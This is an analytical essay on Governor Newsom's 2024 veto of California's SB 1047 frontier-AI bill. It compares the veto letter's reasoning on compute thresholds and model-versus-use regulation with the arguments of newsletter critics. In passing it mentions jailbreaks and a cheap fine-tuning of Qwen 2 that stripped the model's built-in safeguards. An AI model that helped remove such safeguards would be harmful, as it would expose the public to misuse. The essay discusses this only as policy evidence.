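# Which critics' arguments Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 adopted

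## The bill, the veto and the newsletters that opposed the bill

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have put legal safety duties on companies training the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, giving his reasons in a letter to the State Senate.

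By then people had argued about the bill for months, often in email newsletters and blogs, where a handful of researchers, journalists and policy writers criticized it. Several of their complaints appear, or seem to, in Newsom's letter. To identify the ones he adopted, we first need to know what the bill required, because it changed a lot before it reached him, and some of the best-known criticisms were of clauses that had been removed by then.

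### What the bill required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power costing more than $100 million at market prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. From 2027, a state agency would have reset both operation counts every year, while the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation.

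These thresholds were high in 2024. That July, the journalist Timothy B. Lee pointed out in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* that Meta's Llama 3.1, then the most powerful model that anyone could freely download, had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the threshold. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, acknowledged in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation* that it would not have applied to any model then available to the public.

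The bill would have required developers to guard against "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; losses on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them; and other harms of comparable severity. Harm from information an ordinary person could find without the model did not count.

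Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to promptly shut down every copy under its control, excluding copies that others had downloaded. It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown. The public would have received a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could have requested the full one. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. It could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

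Most of this rested on reasonable care, a standard from negligence law that requires sensible precautions, not a guarantee. A court could consider the quality of the protocol, whether the developer had followed it and how it compared with rival developers' protocols, but none of these factors would be decisive. The duty also covered derivative models, the copies and modified versions that other people might make. This alarmed publishers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. The clause on fine-tuned derivatives is oddly drafted. Taken literally, it covers a copy fine-tuned below the 3 × 10^25 threshold only if that fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a cheap modification that removed safeguards might have escaped it.

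The bill would also have required developers to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from January 2026, undergo a yearly independent audit. It would have protected employees from retaliation if they took their concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, even when the dangerous model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. A violation that caused injury or damage, or imminently threatened public safety, would have carried a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sued for damages and injunctions.

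A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance that the state's Government Operations Agency drew up. The governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members, subject to Senate confirmation. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model, and it would have started planning for a public cluster called CalCompute.

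### From introduction to veto

Wiener later told the Lawfare podcast that the bill grew out of dinners and salons where people working on AI worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges from the labs. It was introduced on 7 February 2024 (FastDemocracy, 2024). The main co-sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group led by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, who thinks AI is likely to threaten human existence. In April the bill was still called the "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act" (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), and "Systems" was later changed to "Models".

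The first version of the bill was much broader than the last. Ball quoted it at length that same week in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*. This version would have covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and any model that could match such a model's performance, however little it had cost. Before training a model, a developer could have certified under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities. Otherwise, the developer would have had to follow stricter rules. A new Frontier Model Division would have overseen all this and charged developers fees.

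The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). As the bill moved through the Assembly, Wiener dropped the similar-performance test and added the $100 million condition. In August he made further concessions, many of them at the request of Anthropic, the AI company that develops Claude, which had offered its support if he amended the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in his newsletter post *Guide to SB 1047* that the changes weakened it somewhat to meet objections. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and gave most of its important functions to the Board of Frontier Models. The July text still required "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk, while the final text requires reasonable care, and the final compliance statement does not mention perjury. These changes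 did not persuade Ball, who wrote in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the division survived in all but name and that his main criticisms had hardly changed since February.

The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August and the Senate agreed to it the next day. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), it reached Newsom on 9 September. Ball had said in a June interview, which Nathan Lambert quoted in Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, that California legislators sometimes pass a bill unanimously and leave the governor to veto it. In July, Lee had called a veto the opponents' best chance.

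In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) made three main objections: that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public "a false sense of security", that it ignored where and how people used a model, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not, and wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2024) noted that Newsom did not deny that the bill was a serious attempt to govern the most powerful systems. A year later he signed a narrower successor, SB 53.

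### The newsletter critics

Newsletters were split on the bill. Mowshowitz backed it, and Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, whose author had started out sceptical, relayed Mowshowitz's conclusion that it was pretty good. The opponents were a mixed group and did not all object to the same thing.

Ball opposed the bill the longest, attacking successive drafts in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In April, the economics blog Marginal Revolution brought his argument to more readers in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). He was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University when he appeared on Lawfare to discuss the veto.

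Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research lab Answer.AI and created the fastai software library, also criticized the bill itself. In April he posted his personal submission to the bill's authors on the company's blog as *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), calling the intent commendable but the definitions far too broad. He returned to the subject in June in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). Andrew Ng, a machine-learning pioneer with a regular letter in the newsletter The Batch, asked readers to speak out against the bill in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in Interconnects that the bill was on the wrong side of history on compute thresholds and on whether to regulate models or whole systems.

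Brian Chau was the most combative of these critics. In a post in his newsletter, From the New World, he called on California to block the bill outright and criticized the perjury rule, the Frontier Model Division and the similar-performance test. The enrolled text contains none of the three. Chau did not think the amendments had fixed the bill, and in August he wrote in the same newsletter that it would still harm AI research, especially open source.

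Lee, who writes Understanding AI and has a master's degree in computer science, was milder. He had spent a week talking to both camps before publishing in July. He credited Wiener with narrowing the bill in important ways and noted that some critics were still attacking provisions no longer in it. He faulted the narrowed bill for its likely effect on large open-weight models.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized the approach behind SB 1047 but not the bill itself. Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton, where Kapoor was then a doctoral student. Kapoor says their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil and now AI as Normal Technology, now has more than 90,000 readers. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* never mentions SB 1047. It appeared on 12 March 2024, when the bill was five weeks old, according to the date in the newsletter's *AI safety* listing. In it they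 reject the idea that anyone can judge safety by examining a model apart from its use, and they remark in passing that policymakers had settled on 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily". In a second essay, dated 26 July in the same listing, they argue against basing policy on numerical estimates of extinction risk.

The essayist Rohit Krishnan published his Strange Loop Canon post on the day of the veto. He mentions having argued over the bill's merits before, but the post responds to Newsom. Krishnan read the veto message as a complaint about regulating general capabilities instead of uses, not about regulating too early.

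### What it takes to adopt an argument

All of these writers disliked SB 1047 or the thinking behind it, and Newsom vetoed it. That agreement is weak evidence that he adopted their arguments, because people often reject the same bill for unrelated reasons, and a politician looking for reasons to refuse a bill will have plenty to choose from.

Newsom adopted a critic's argument only if he made the same claim and used it to support the same kind of policy. Two people who call a compute threshold arbitrary may disagree about whether to remove it or extend the law to smaller models. The critics also sometimes wanted different policies. Howard and Ng both urged lawmakers to regulate applications of AI, but Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, treated "use-based" regulation as a threat that the veto might make more likely.

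Newsom's grounds must also match the critic's. Two people can agree that a bill ignores how people use AI, one because no developer can foresee what its customers will do, the other because hospitals and courts need their own rules. The argument must also predate the veto on 29 September. This excludes Krishnan's post and Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024), in which Lee, writing the day after the veto, made his fullest case for regulating systems rather than models.

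Shared wording and a known route from a writer to the governor's office both strengthen a match. But wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because writers repeated arguments made by others. Ng credited Narayanan and Kapoor with the point that safety is a property of applications, not models. Chau's August post quotes Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, on how little evidence lay behind the bill. A phrase that Newsom shares with a newsletter could have reached him through a letter from Congress, a lobbyist, or the wider debate, in which by September nearly everyone was repeating everyone else. So "adopted" means only that Newsom made the critics' argument; showing that he got it from them would take evidence of the route.

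Newsom's use of an argument does not show that the argument was right. Ng's letter after the veto, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), quoted Newsom's lines on evidence as if the governor's agreement counted in their favour. But Newsom could have repeated a mistaken argument because it was popular, or left out a sound one because it was awkward to put in a letter. Whether a small model can be as dangerous as a large one, for instance, depends on what small models can do, not on whether Newsom agreed.

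## The objection that the bill covered only large models

Newsom objected to the bill's scope in two sentences of the veto message. He wrote that SB 1047 dealt only with the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". Californians might therefore believe that the state had AI under control when it did not. He added that the bill might hold back useful innovation, in which case Californians could lose its benefits without getting the protection they expected.

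The final bill did cover only large models. Newsom's claim that small ones may prove as dangerous is a prediction, and he named no small model that worried him. His conclusion about public confidence also assumes that people would think the law reached further than it did. The bill's supporters had spent months explaining how little it covered. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, they promised duties for only "an extremely small set of AI developers". In August, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, pointed out in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that no model then available would reach the threshold. Official language was sometimes grander. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the amended bill as "a strong framework for effective oversight" in the face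 of possible human extinction. That sentence, read alone, might well have given someone a false sense of security.

The same complaint applies to any law that deals with part of a problem. In the veto message, Newsom also took credit for signing more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI, and he did not raise the concern that a law about one risk would make people complacent about the others.

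Newsom's objection makes more sense as a complaint about how the bill selected models than about how few it covered. Earlier in the veto message, he described the choice as one between a threshold based on cost and computation and an evaluation of "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". On this reading, he wanted the law to select models by risk instead of size, which would cover some small models and exempt some large ones. Several critics also disliked the compute threshold, but they didn't want the law to cover anything more.

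### Ball's complaint in February

Ball, by contrast, objected that the bill covered too much. In Hyperdimensional he criticized its similar-performance test, which relied on the usual benchmarks for state-of-the-art foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build. Safety advocates had defended a high threshold by arguing that only large companies could reach it. Ball answered that the performance test invalidated this defense because it applied regardless of a model's cost.

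Ball explained that open-source developers compete on efficiency. Almost every week, a new open model matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, with a small fraction of its parameters. A startup that matched the newest models in the same way would have been subject to the whole law. Another clause covered models that fell below "the relevant threshold" on one benchmark but had "similar general capability". Ball could not find where the bill defined the threshold or what the capability had to be similar to, and he thought the clause might cover every general-purpose model.

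Other readers understood the performance test as he did. In a client summary dated 20 February, the law firm DLA Piper (2024) listed it as a separate way for a model to fall under the bill. The test still appeared in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 2 April. According to a footnote, the words "in 2024" had stayed in the definition by mistake, and Wiener had agreed to remove them.

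In the California Legislature's text of 16 April, the alternative test covered any model trained with enough computing power to match or beat what 10^26 operations would have achieved in 2024. Because that standard was fixed at the 2024 frontier, smaller and smaller training runs would have met it as training methods improved, and the problem Ball had identified would have grown over time.

By mid-June, legislators had removed the performance test, the mechanism in the bill that came closest to covering small models as capable as large ones. Ball had objected to including the test. Newsom later objected that the bill ignored small models, a gap left by the test's removal. He therefore did not adopt Ball's argument on scope.

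### Critics who thought size a poor guide

Narayanan and Kapoor call the 10^26 threshold arbitrary in "AI as Normal Technology," but that is no reason to think small models are more dangerous than large ones. Someone persuaded by their criticism would drop the threshold, not lower it. The same is true of Ng's call to regulate applications.

Howard came closest to Newsom's claim when he wrote in his June article that the potential for harm from AI models is "not necessarily tied to their size or complexity". He cited Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an algorithm wrongly cut thousands of people off from social services, and the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which describes dozens of harmful models, many of them small and simple.

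These examples prove his sentence, but SB 1047 was meant to prevent a different kind of harm. A crude welfare formula can ruin lives, but it doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Howard also didn't want the law to cover small models. He proposed replacing "covered model" with "covered system" and adding up the compute of all the models in the system, including merged and fine-tuned ones. The total would still have had to exceed the threshold, so the law would not have covered a small system.

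Howard made another argument close to the idea of false security. He thought the bill's definition of an AI model left out base models, which developers train only to predict missing words and then adapt for other purposes. As written, he thought, the bill would cover hardly any large models, which would have made it much weaker than it looked. But the problem was in the wording, and after hearing from the Assembly's privacy committee, Howard attributed it in an update to an error in the definition.

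Investors instead used the weak link between size and ability to argue that the bill would come to cover startups. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Anjney Midha (2024), a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), compared the number of training operations to the amount of steel in a car, which is a poor guide to what the car can do. Midha predicted that models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations would soon match the abilities of a 10^26 model, and that the threshold would then "quickly expand" to cover startups.

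That conclusion doesn't follow. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls below a threshold of 10^26, however capable it is. Startups would exceed that threshold if computing power became cheap enough for them to afford 10^26 operations, but by the time of the interview the bill also had the $100 million condition, and cheaper computing would have brought models below that amount. Midha did discuss that amendment, objecting that no one knew which costs to count, such as salaries, data or earlier training runs. The final text resolves most of this by counting only computing power at market prices.

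Still, Midha shared the premise Newsom needed, that small models will catch up with large ones. But he didn't think this made the small ones dangerous. He called AI models "neutral pieces of technology", dismissed catastrophic risk as largely science fiction and opposed any liability for model developers.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), also from June, contains a more careful version of the point. The signatories warned that a company whose model crossed the threshold would stay regulated forever, while a competitor could train a model six months later, after computing costs had fallen. Because the bill priced a training run at the market rate on the day it began, the later model could have come in under $100 million and avoided regulation, even if it was just as capable. Newsom could have used this example, but the letter presents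 it as unfair to the company that spent more, not as a danger to the public.

By August some opponents were attacking the bill as ineffective. In a letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) wrote that the bill would not achieve its goals, and the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that it did "not ultimately protect Californians against unsafe AI". Both complaints are broader than Newsom's, which was that the bill covered only large models. The Chamber went on to call for a national approach, which is unrelated to model size.

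The phrase "false sense of security" does not appear in Ball's February post, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, or Midha's interview. It is a stock phrase that someone may well have used in one of the many other letters and posts about the bill, so neither its presence nor its absence in a text would show whether Newsom's staff took it from a critic. Howard and Midha shared Newsom's premise that size is a poor guide, but neither argued that the law would mislead the public by leaving small models out.

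### Two models compared

Suppose one company spends $120 million on computing power to train a general-purpose model that its customers use for customer service, while another spends $5 million on a model specialized in biology. Reporters drew a similar contrast in a news report on the veto, which Mowshowitz quoted on his Substack, thezvi. They observed that smaller models sometimes handle electrical grids and medical records while bigger ones do low-risk work such as customer service.

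Suppose also that computing power costs one dollar per 10^18 operations, so 10^26 operations cost $100 million. The large model then takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold, and the biology model takes 5 × 10^24, a twentieth of the threshold.

| | $120 million model | $5 million biology model |
|---|---|---|
| February draft | Covered | Covered only if its general abilities matched those of the largest models |
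| Final bill | Covered | Not covered |
| Ball in February | Objected to the burden on developers | Objected to covering cheap models that performed well |
| Veto message | Objected to strict standards for basic functions | Objected to leaving out small models that might be more dangerous |

The February draft probably would not have covered the biology model either. Its performance test used benchmarks for general-purpose foundation models, and a model that was excellent at designing proteins but poor at everything else would have scored badly on them. The test would have covered a cheap general-purpose model, which is what Ball had in mind. Newsom's message refers to "smaller, specialized models", and the bill had a gap in its coverage of those from the beginning.

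Under the final bill, the company with the $120 million model would have had to test it, write a safety protocol and pay for audits even if every customer used it only to track parcels. A supporter would answer that the same model might also be capable in biology, which its use for tracking parcels would not reveal. The customers would have had no duties under the bill unless they retrained the model on an enormous scale.

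The bill's safety rules would have imposed no duties on the biology company. The whistleblower clause also covered models too small for the rest of the bill, but only when the employer was a developer of a covered model or one of that developer's contractors. The bill would have protected a worker alarmed about the $5 million model if the company with the $120 million model had also built it, but not if the worker's employer was a startup that had built no other models.

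The gap widens if the biology company spends its $5 million fine-tuning a copy of the $120 million model. Under the June text described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that copy would have counted as a derivative of a covered model, so the original developer would have had to guard against its misuse. Read literally, the $10 million condition in the California Legislature's final text excludes the copy. Newsom does not mention this in his message, although it would have illustrated his point better than anything he included.

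### Why legislators used size

The simplest defence of a size threshold is that it spares small companies. The legal blog Inside Global Tech described the dollar condition as designed to exclude their models. After the veto, the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quoted, called low barriers to entry for startups a very good reason to treat the most expensive models differently. Opponents had kept warning that the bill would burden small developers. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists which developers the bill covered among the four most significant things opponents got wrong.

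Size also has a practical advantage, because a company knows its computing budget before training a model but doesn't know how dangerous the model will be until it can test it. Earlier drafts exempted developers from most of the duties if they showed in advance that a model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this was a catch-22, because developers had to decide whether a model was exempt before training it but couldn't test it until it was trained. The Assembly committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it.

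A law based on "actual risks regardless of these factors" would run into a similar difficulty for every developer, including small ones. Someone would have to evaluate the $5 million biology model to find out whether the law applied to it. That may be worth doing for biology models, where lawmakers could name the field. But requiring it for all models would burden startups much more than anything in SB 1047, and Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom would have signed a broader bill.

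Michael Cohen, another critic of the veto quoted in the same post, suggested that the state could have started with large models and amended the law later. Supporters could also point out that the bill required the Government Operations Agency to revise the compute threshold every year to keep up with the technology and apply to models posing a significant risk of critical harm.

That answer is weaker than it sounds, because only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million floor. In June, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that new legislation might be needed to change the floor if a 10^26 model came to cost less than $100 million and proved capable of critical harm.

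A newly trained model is covered only if its training exceeds the compute threshold and costs more than $100 million. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, the two limits are equal, at 10^26 operations. If the price halves, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations then costs $75 million and is not covered, even though it is well over the compute threshold. The agency could cut that threshold to a hundredth of its original value, and the model would still not be covered because its training cost less than $100 million.

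So the agency could have narrowed the law by raising *T*, but lowering *T* could have widened it only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. As computing prices fell, that limit would have excluded larger and larger models, and no revision of *T* could have reached the $5 million model. Newsom was right about the bill on this point, because it would have become worse at covering cheap, capable models unless the legislature amended it.

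### Whether compute tracks danger

Whether leaving out smaller models would have exposed Californians to harm depends on how closely a model's danger tracks the computing power used to train it, which the committee's staff did not claim to know. The most advanced models of June 2024 had used about a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, and the staff thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, could cause a critical harm. Models trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause such harm, or models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. The European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's.

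There was already good evidence in 2024 that small general-purpose models catch up with larger ones. GPT-3.5 had hundreds of billions of parameters when ChatGPT came out in 2022, and just over a year later Ball reported that much smaller models were matching it. The computing power needed for training may have fallen less than the number of parameters, since a developer can train a small model for longer on more data. The trend still supports Newsom's objection, because if a certain level of ability is dangerous, developers will eventually reach it with far less computing power than the first ones needed.

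But some developer has to reach a given capability first, and on this pattern it will usually be a company with a very large model. A law on large models would then give the public early notice of what small ones would soon be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are critical of compute thresholds, argued similarly in AI as Normal Technology that testers should study the most advanced models to find out what attackers would soon be capable of, so that others could prepare defences. A size threshold works reasonably well for giving early notice, but it is a poor way to control every dangerous model, and gets worse each year.

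The threshold is harder to defend for fine-tuning. The committee's staff cited leaked figures, which they thought roughly right, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They compared this with OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of the training data. The bill set its fine-tuning threshold at nearly a third of the original training compute, and the staff admitted to "a clear disconnect".

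Howard's argument had merit. Developers of a model called Dolphin had retrained the Chinese model Qwen 2 for about 0.03 per cent of its original training time. This changed its output on Xinjiang from calling the detention camps a lie to describing the mass detention of Uyghurs there. The same method can remove safeguards against helping with weapons. These examples show that compute is a poor guide to how a modified model will behave. They don't show that small models are dangerous, because the models' abilities came from a large training run that someone else had paid for. If anything, they are a reason to look closely at large models before anyone can download them.

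None of this evidence is about specialized models. A biology model that is less capable overall than a general-purpose one can still be dangerous if it is good at a harmful part of biology. Newsom's prediction may be right about such models, but he offered no evidence for it, although he demanded "empirical evidence and science" from the bill.

Narayanan and Kapoor would have asked Newsom for evidence that small models could be dangerous. They doubted that language models gave bioterrorists much help, since the information was already on the internet and the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures without killing them and spreading the result. They judged a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. A model that designs new biological molecules might add risk that a chatbot repeating textbooks does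 not, but someone would have to measure that risk, whether the model cost $5 million or $120 million.

In 2025, Newsom signed SB 53 even though it, too, excluded small models. Legislators had narrowed the bill by, among other changes, excluding foundation models below its compute threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*.

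## The objection that the bill regulated models and not their uses

Newsom's second objection was that SB 1047 took no account of how AI was used, including whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Instead, he wrote, the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system carried them out. The Office of the Governor of California (2024) quoted this passage in its press release announcing the veto.

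### Checking the claim against the bill

The first half of the complaint is accurate. Under the bill's final text, a developer had the same duties whether its model was used in a hospital or a warehouse. The closest thing to an exception was a clause requiring developers to consider whether shutting down a model would disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill also didn't cover most of what goes wrong in high-risk settings. If a hospital's AI misread a scan and a patient died, or a bank's AI turned down borrowers because of their race, neither would have come close to meeting the bill's definition of a critical harm.

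The claim about basic functions is misleading. The bill set no standards for functions, and it put no duties on a business that only used a model. Suppose a shop builds a customer-service chatbot on a covered model. The chatbot would arguably have been a derivative, since the definition included a copy of the model "combined with other software", but the shop would have had nothing to file. The model's developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, which a chatbot answering questions about refunds is unlikely to cause. If the developer had already sent the Attorney General a statement for the underlying model, it would not have had to send another when the chatbot launched.

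Mowshowitz made much the same point on thezvi in a line-by-line reply to the veto message, writing that the bill's restrictions concerned only whether a model was safe to release. He overstated this a little when he added that a developer was "in the clear" after that, because audits, yearly reviews and incident reports would have continued after release.

Newsom's sentence is true in the sense that a developer could not have escaped the duties by showing that its customers did nothing risky. Whether those duties were "stringent" is a matter of opinion. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the June version's requirements "not onerous" and said that developers already claimed to be doing similar risk assessments. The final text also let the burden vary with the danger, since security measures had to be appropriate to the particular model's risks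 and testing could take the model's safeguards into account.

Newsom did not consistently hold to the principle of regulating uses and not models, either. Thezvi's list of the AI bills he signed that session includes AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data before release. The requirement applies whatever the system is for, unless its only purpose is security, flying aircraft or national defence. A developer therefore has to document a recipe chatbot as fully as one that gives medical advice.

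### Why Narayanan and Kapoor looked outside the model

In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued against judging AI safety by the model alone in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password or installing malicious software. In their small tests, language models used public information about individuals to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to them.

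A phishing email can have the same text as an ordinary email. It might say that a project deadline is close and ask the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, or the web page behind a link, and the model that writes the email has no access to either. A marketing department might ask for nearly identical text. A developer could ensure that a model never wrote a phishing email only by stopping it from writing emails.

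Narayanan and Kapoor found the same pattern in biology and propaganda. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are general questions about synthetic biology, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A propagandist could ask a model that produces only accurate text to summarize news stories, then add the misleading context afterwards. This might even work better than lying. They cite research that found true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

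This is a different problem from jailbreaking, where a user tricks a model into breaking its rules. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers might eventually fix jailbreaks. But even a model that follows its rules perfectly can't distinguish the marketer from the criminal, because the information that separates them isn't in the request. If developers try to solve this inside the model, the model will help some criminals and refuse many innocent people.

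Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted most defences against misuse to be placed where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these already include email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which have improved over a couple of decades and work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also wanted companies that host models to monitor them for misuse and report it. Someone reviewing an account after hundreds of requests has far more evidence of the user's intent than a single request gives a model, and after an attack, an analyst can also use the attack itself as evidence.

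Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their position places a burden on the rest of society. Now that anyone can fake a realistic video, for example, everyone has to learn not to trust realism, and that burden doesn't fall on developers. They thought developers had a moral duty to bear some of it but saw no legal tool that would make them. They also wanted outsiders to lead the testing of models for dangerous abilities, because a developer would rather not know about a kind of misuse it can't prevent. SB 1047 would have left the testing to developers and required an outside audit of whether they had complied. Newsom didn't raise this criticism of the bill, though it is a fair one.

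The essay allows exceptions for outputs that are harmful however they are used. It supports training models to refuse to produce sexual images of children or reproduce copyrighted text from memory. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person pictured had consented. They still thought a developer might reasonably block all nudity, since people would miss it less than help with email.

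Narayanan and Kapoor also limited their argument mainly to misuse. They thought it applied less strongly to accidents and bias, and they excluded the danger of people relying on a flawed model for legal or medical advice, where they wrote that "studying models makes sense". A doctor who relies on a model's bad advice is an obvious case of the "critical decision-making" that worried Newsom, so it is hard to read his veto message as a restatement of their essay.

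### Ng, Howard and Lee

Ng's version of the argument is simpler and closer to Newsom's. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he distinguished technologies, which are tools with many possible purposes, from applications, which use those tools to meet a particular customer's needs. An electric motor is a technology that can go in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and nobody can tell from the motor whether the blender is safe. If the law held motor makers responsible for every harmful use, Ng argued, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. He wanted regulators to assess applications instead and ban some kinds. He named healthcare as the field with risky applications.

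Ng credited the idea to Narayanan and Kapoor but left out their exceptions and wrote flatly that safety is a property of applications. His analogy also assumes away much of the dispute, because a motor supplies only motion and the bomb maker has to bring the explosives and the expertise. Supporters of SB 1047 worried that a future model would supply the expertise. The final text, which came after Ng's letter, excluded a case similar to the motor in the bomb. When someone combined a model with other software, the resulting harm didn't count unless the model had materially contributed to the software's ability to cause it.

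Howard had also advised legislators in June to regulate "systems, not models". He then discovered that the bill's definition of an AI model came from a definition written for AI systems, which he took as support for his recommendation in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047* (Howard, 2024). The final text still defines artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system" and then regulates models without defining the word "model". Legislators cleared up some of the confusion Howard had found, but they didn't take his advice, and the duties stayed with whoever trained the model.

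Lee made a similar argument in Understanding AI the day after the veto. He imagined a legislator in 1984 who worries that terrorists will use computer chips to set off bombs, or that voyeurs will hide tiny cameras in locker rooms. The legislator requires Intel and Motorola to take reasonable care that their chips pose no unreasonable risk. But a chip maker can't know whether an image sensor will end up in a phone or a spy camera. Lee wrote that companies likewise always combine a model with other components before selling it to consumers, and that a regulator needs to know whether the finished product can act in the physical world, who the customers are and whether a person oversees its decisions.

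These questions resemble Newsom's list more than the phishing example does. Lee argued that people could debate self-driving cars, medical apps or discrimination by hiring software more productively than whether a model is dangerous. He did not think these questions implied less regulation, and he accepted that rules for systems could be stricter than SB 1047.

One of his readers replied that this would be fine if AI were only as dangerous as computer chips. If it might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, the reader wrote, governments would want to regulate its components more like fissile material. Chips and uranium are both ingredients with several uses, but governments treat them differently because someone with uranium can do more damage and is harder to stop. The chip analogy therefore can't settle whether to regulate models, because that depends on what the models can do.

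### Critics who feared use-based rules

Ball agreed with the veto but not with this reason for it. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in Hyperdimensional the day after the veto, he called Newsom wise to reject the bill because it attempted too much at once. He pointed out that the public had seriously debated only one of its major provisions, the one on liability. He then spent much of the post warning against the kind of law that Newsom seemed to want.

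Ball wrote that use-based regulation, in its extreme form, would mean government rules for every industrial use of AI while businesses were still finding out what it was good for. He thought the European Union's AI Act pointed in that direction. A milder form would require companies to write impact assessments before using AI for "high stakes" decisions. But he expected officials to stretch that phrase to cover practically everything valuable, as they had stretched "critical infrastructure" to include casinos and ballparks.

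Ball said that California already did something like this to its own contractors. Rules that followed from an executive order by Newsom required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI. He compared this to filing paperwork with the government every time you wanted to do something new with a computer. Newsom's office has since gone further, announcing in *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) that the state would explore stronger standards, including on privacy and security, for AI companies that want its business.

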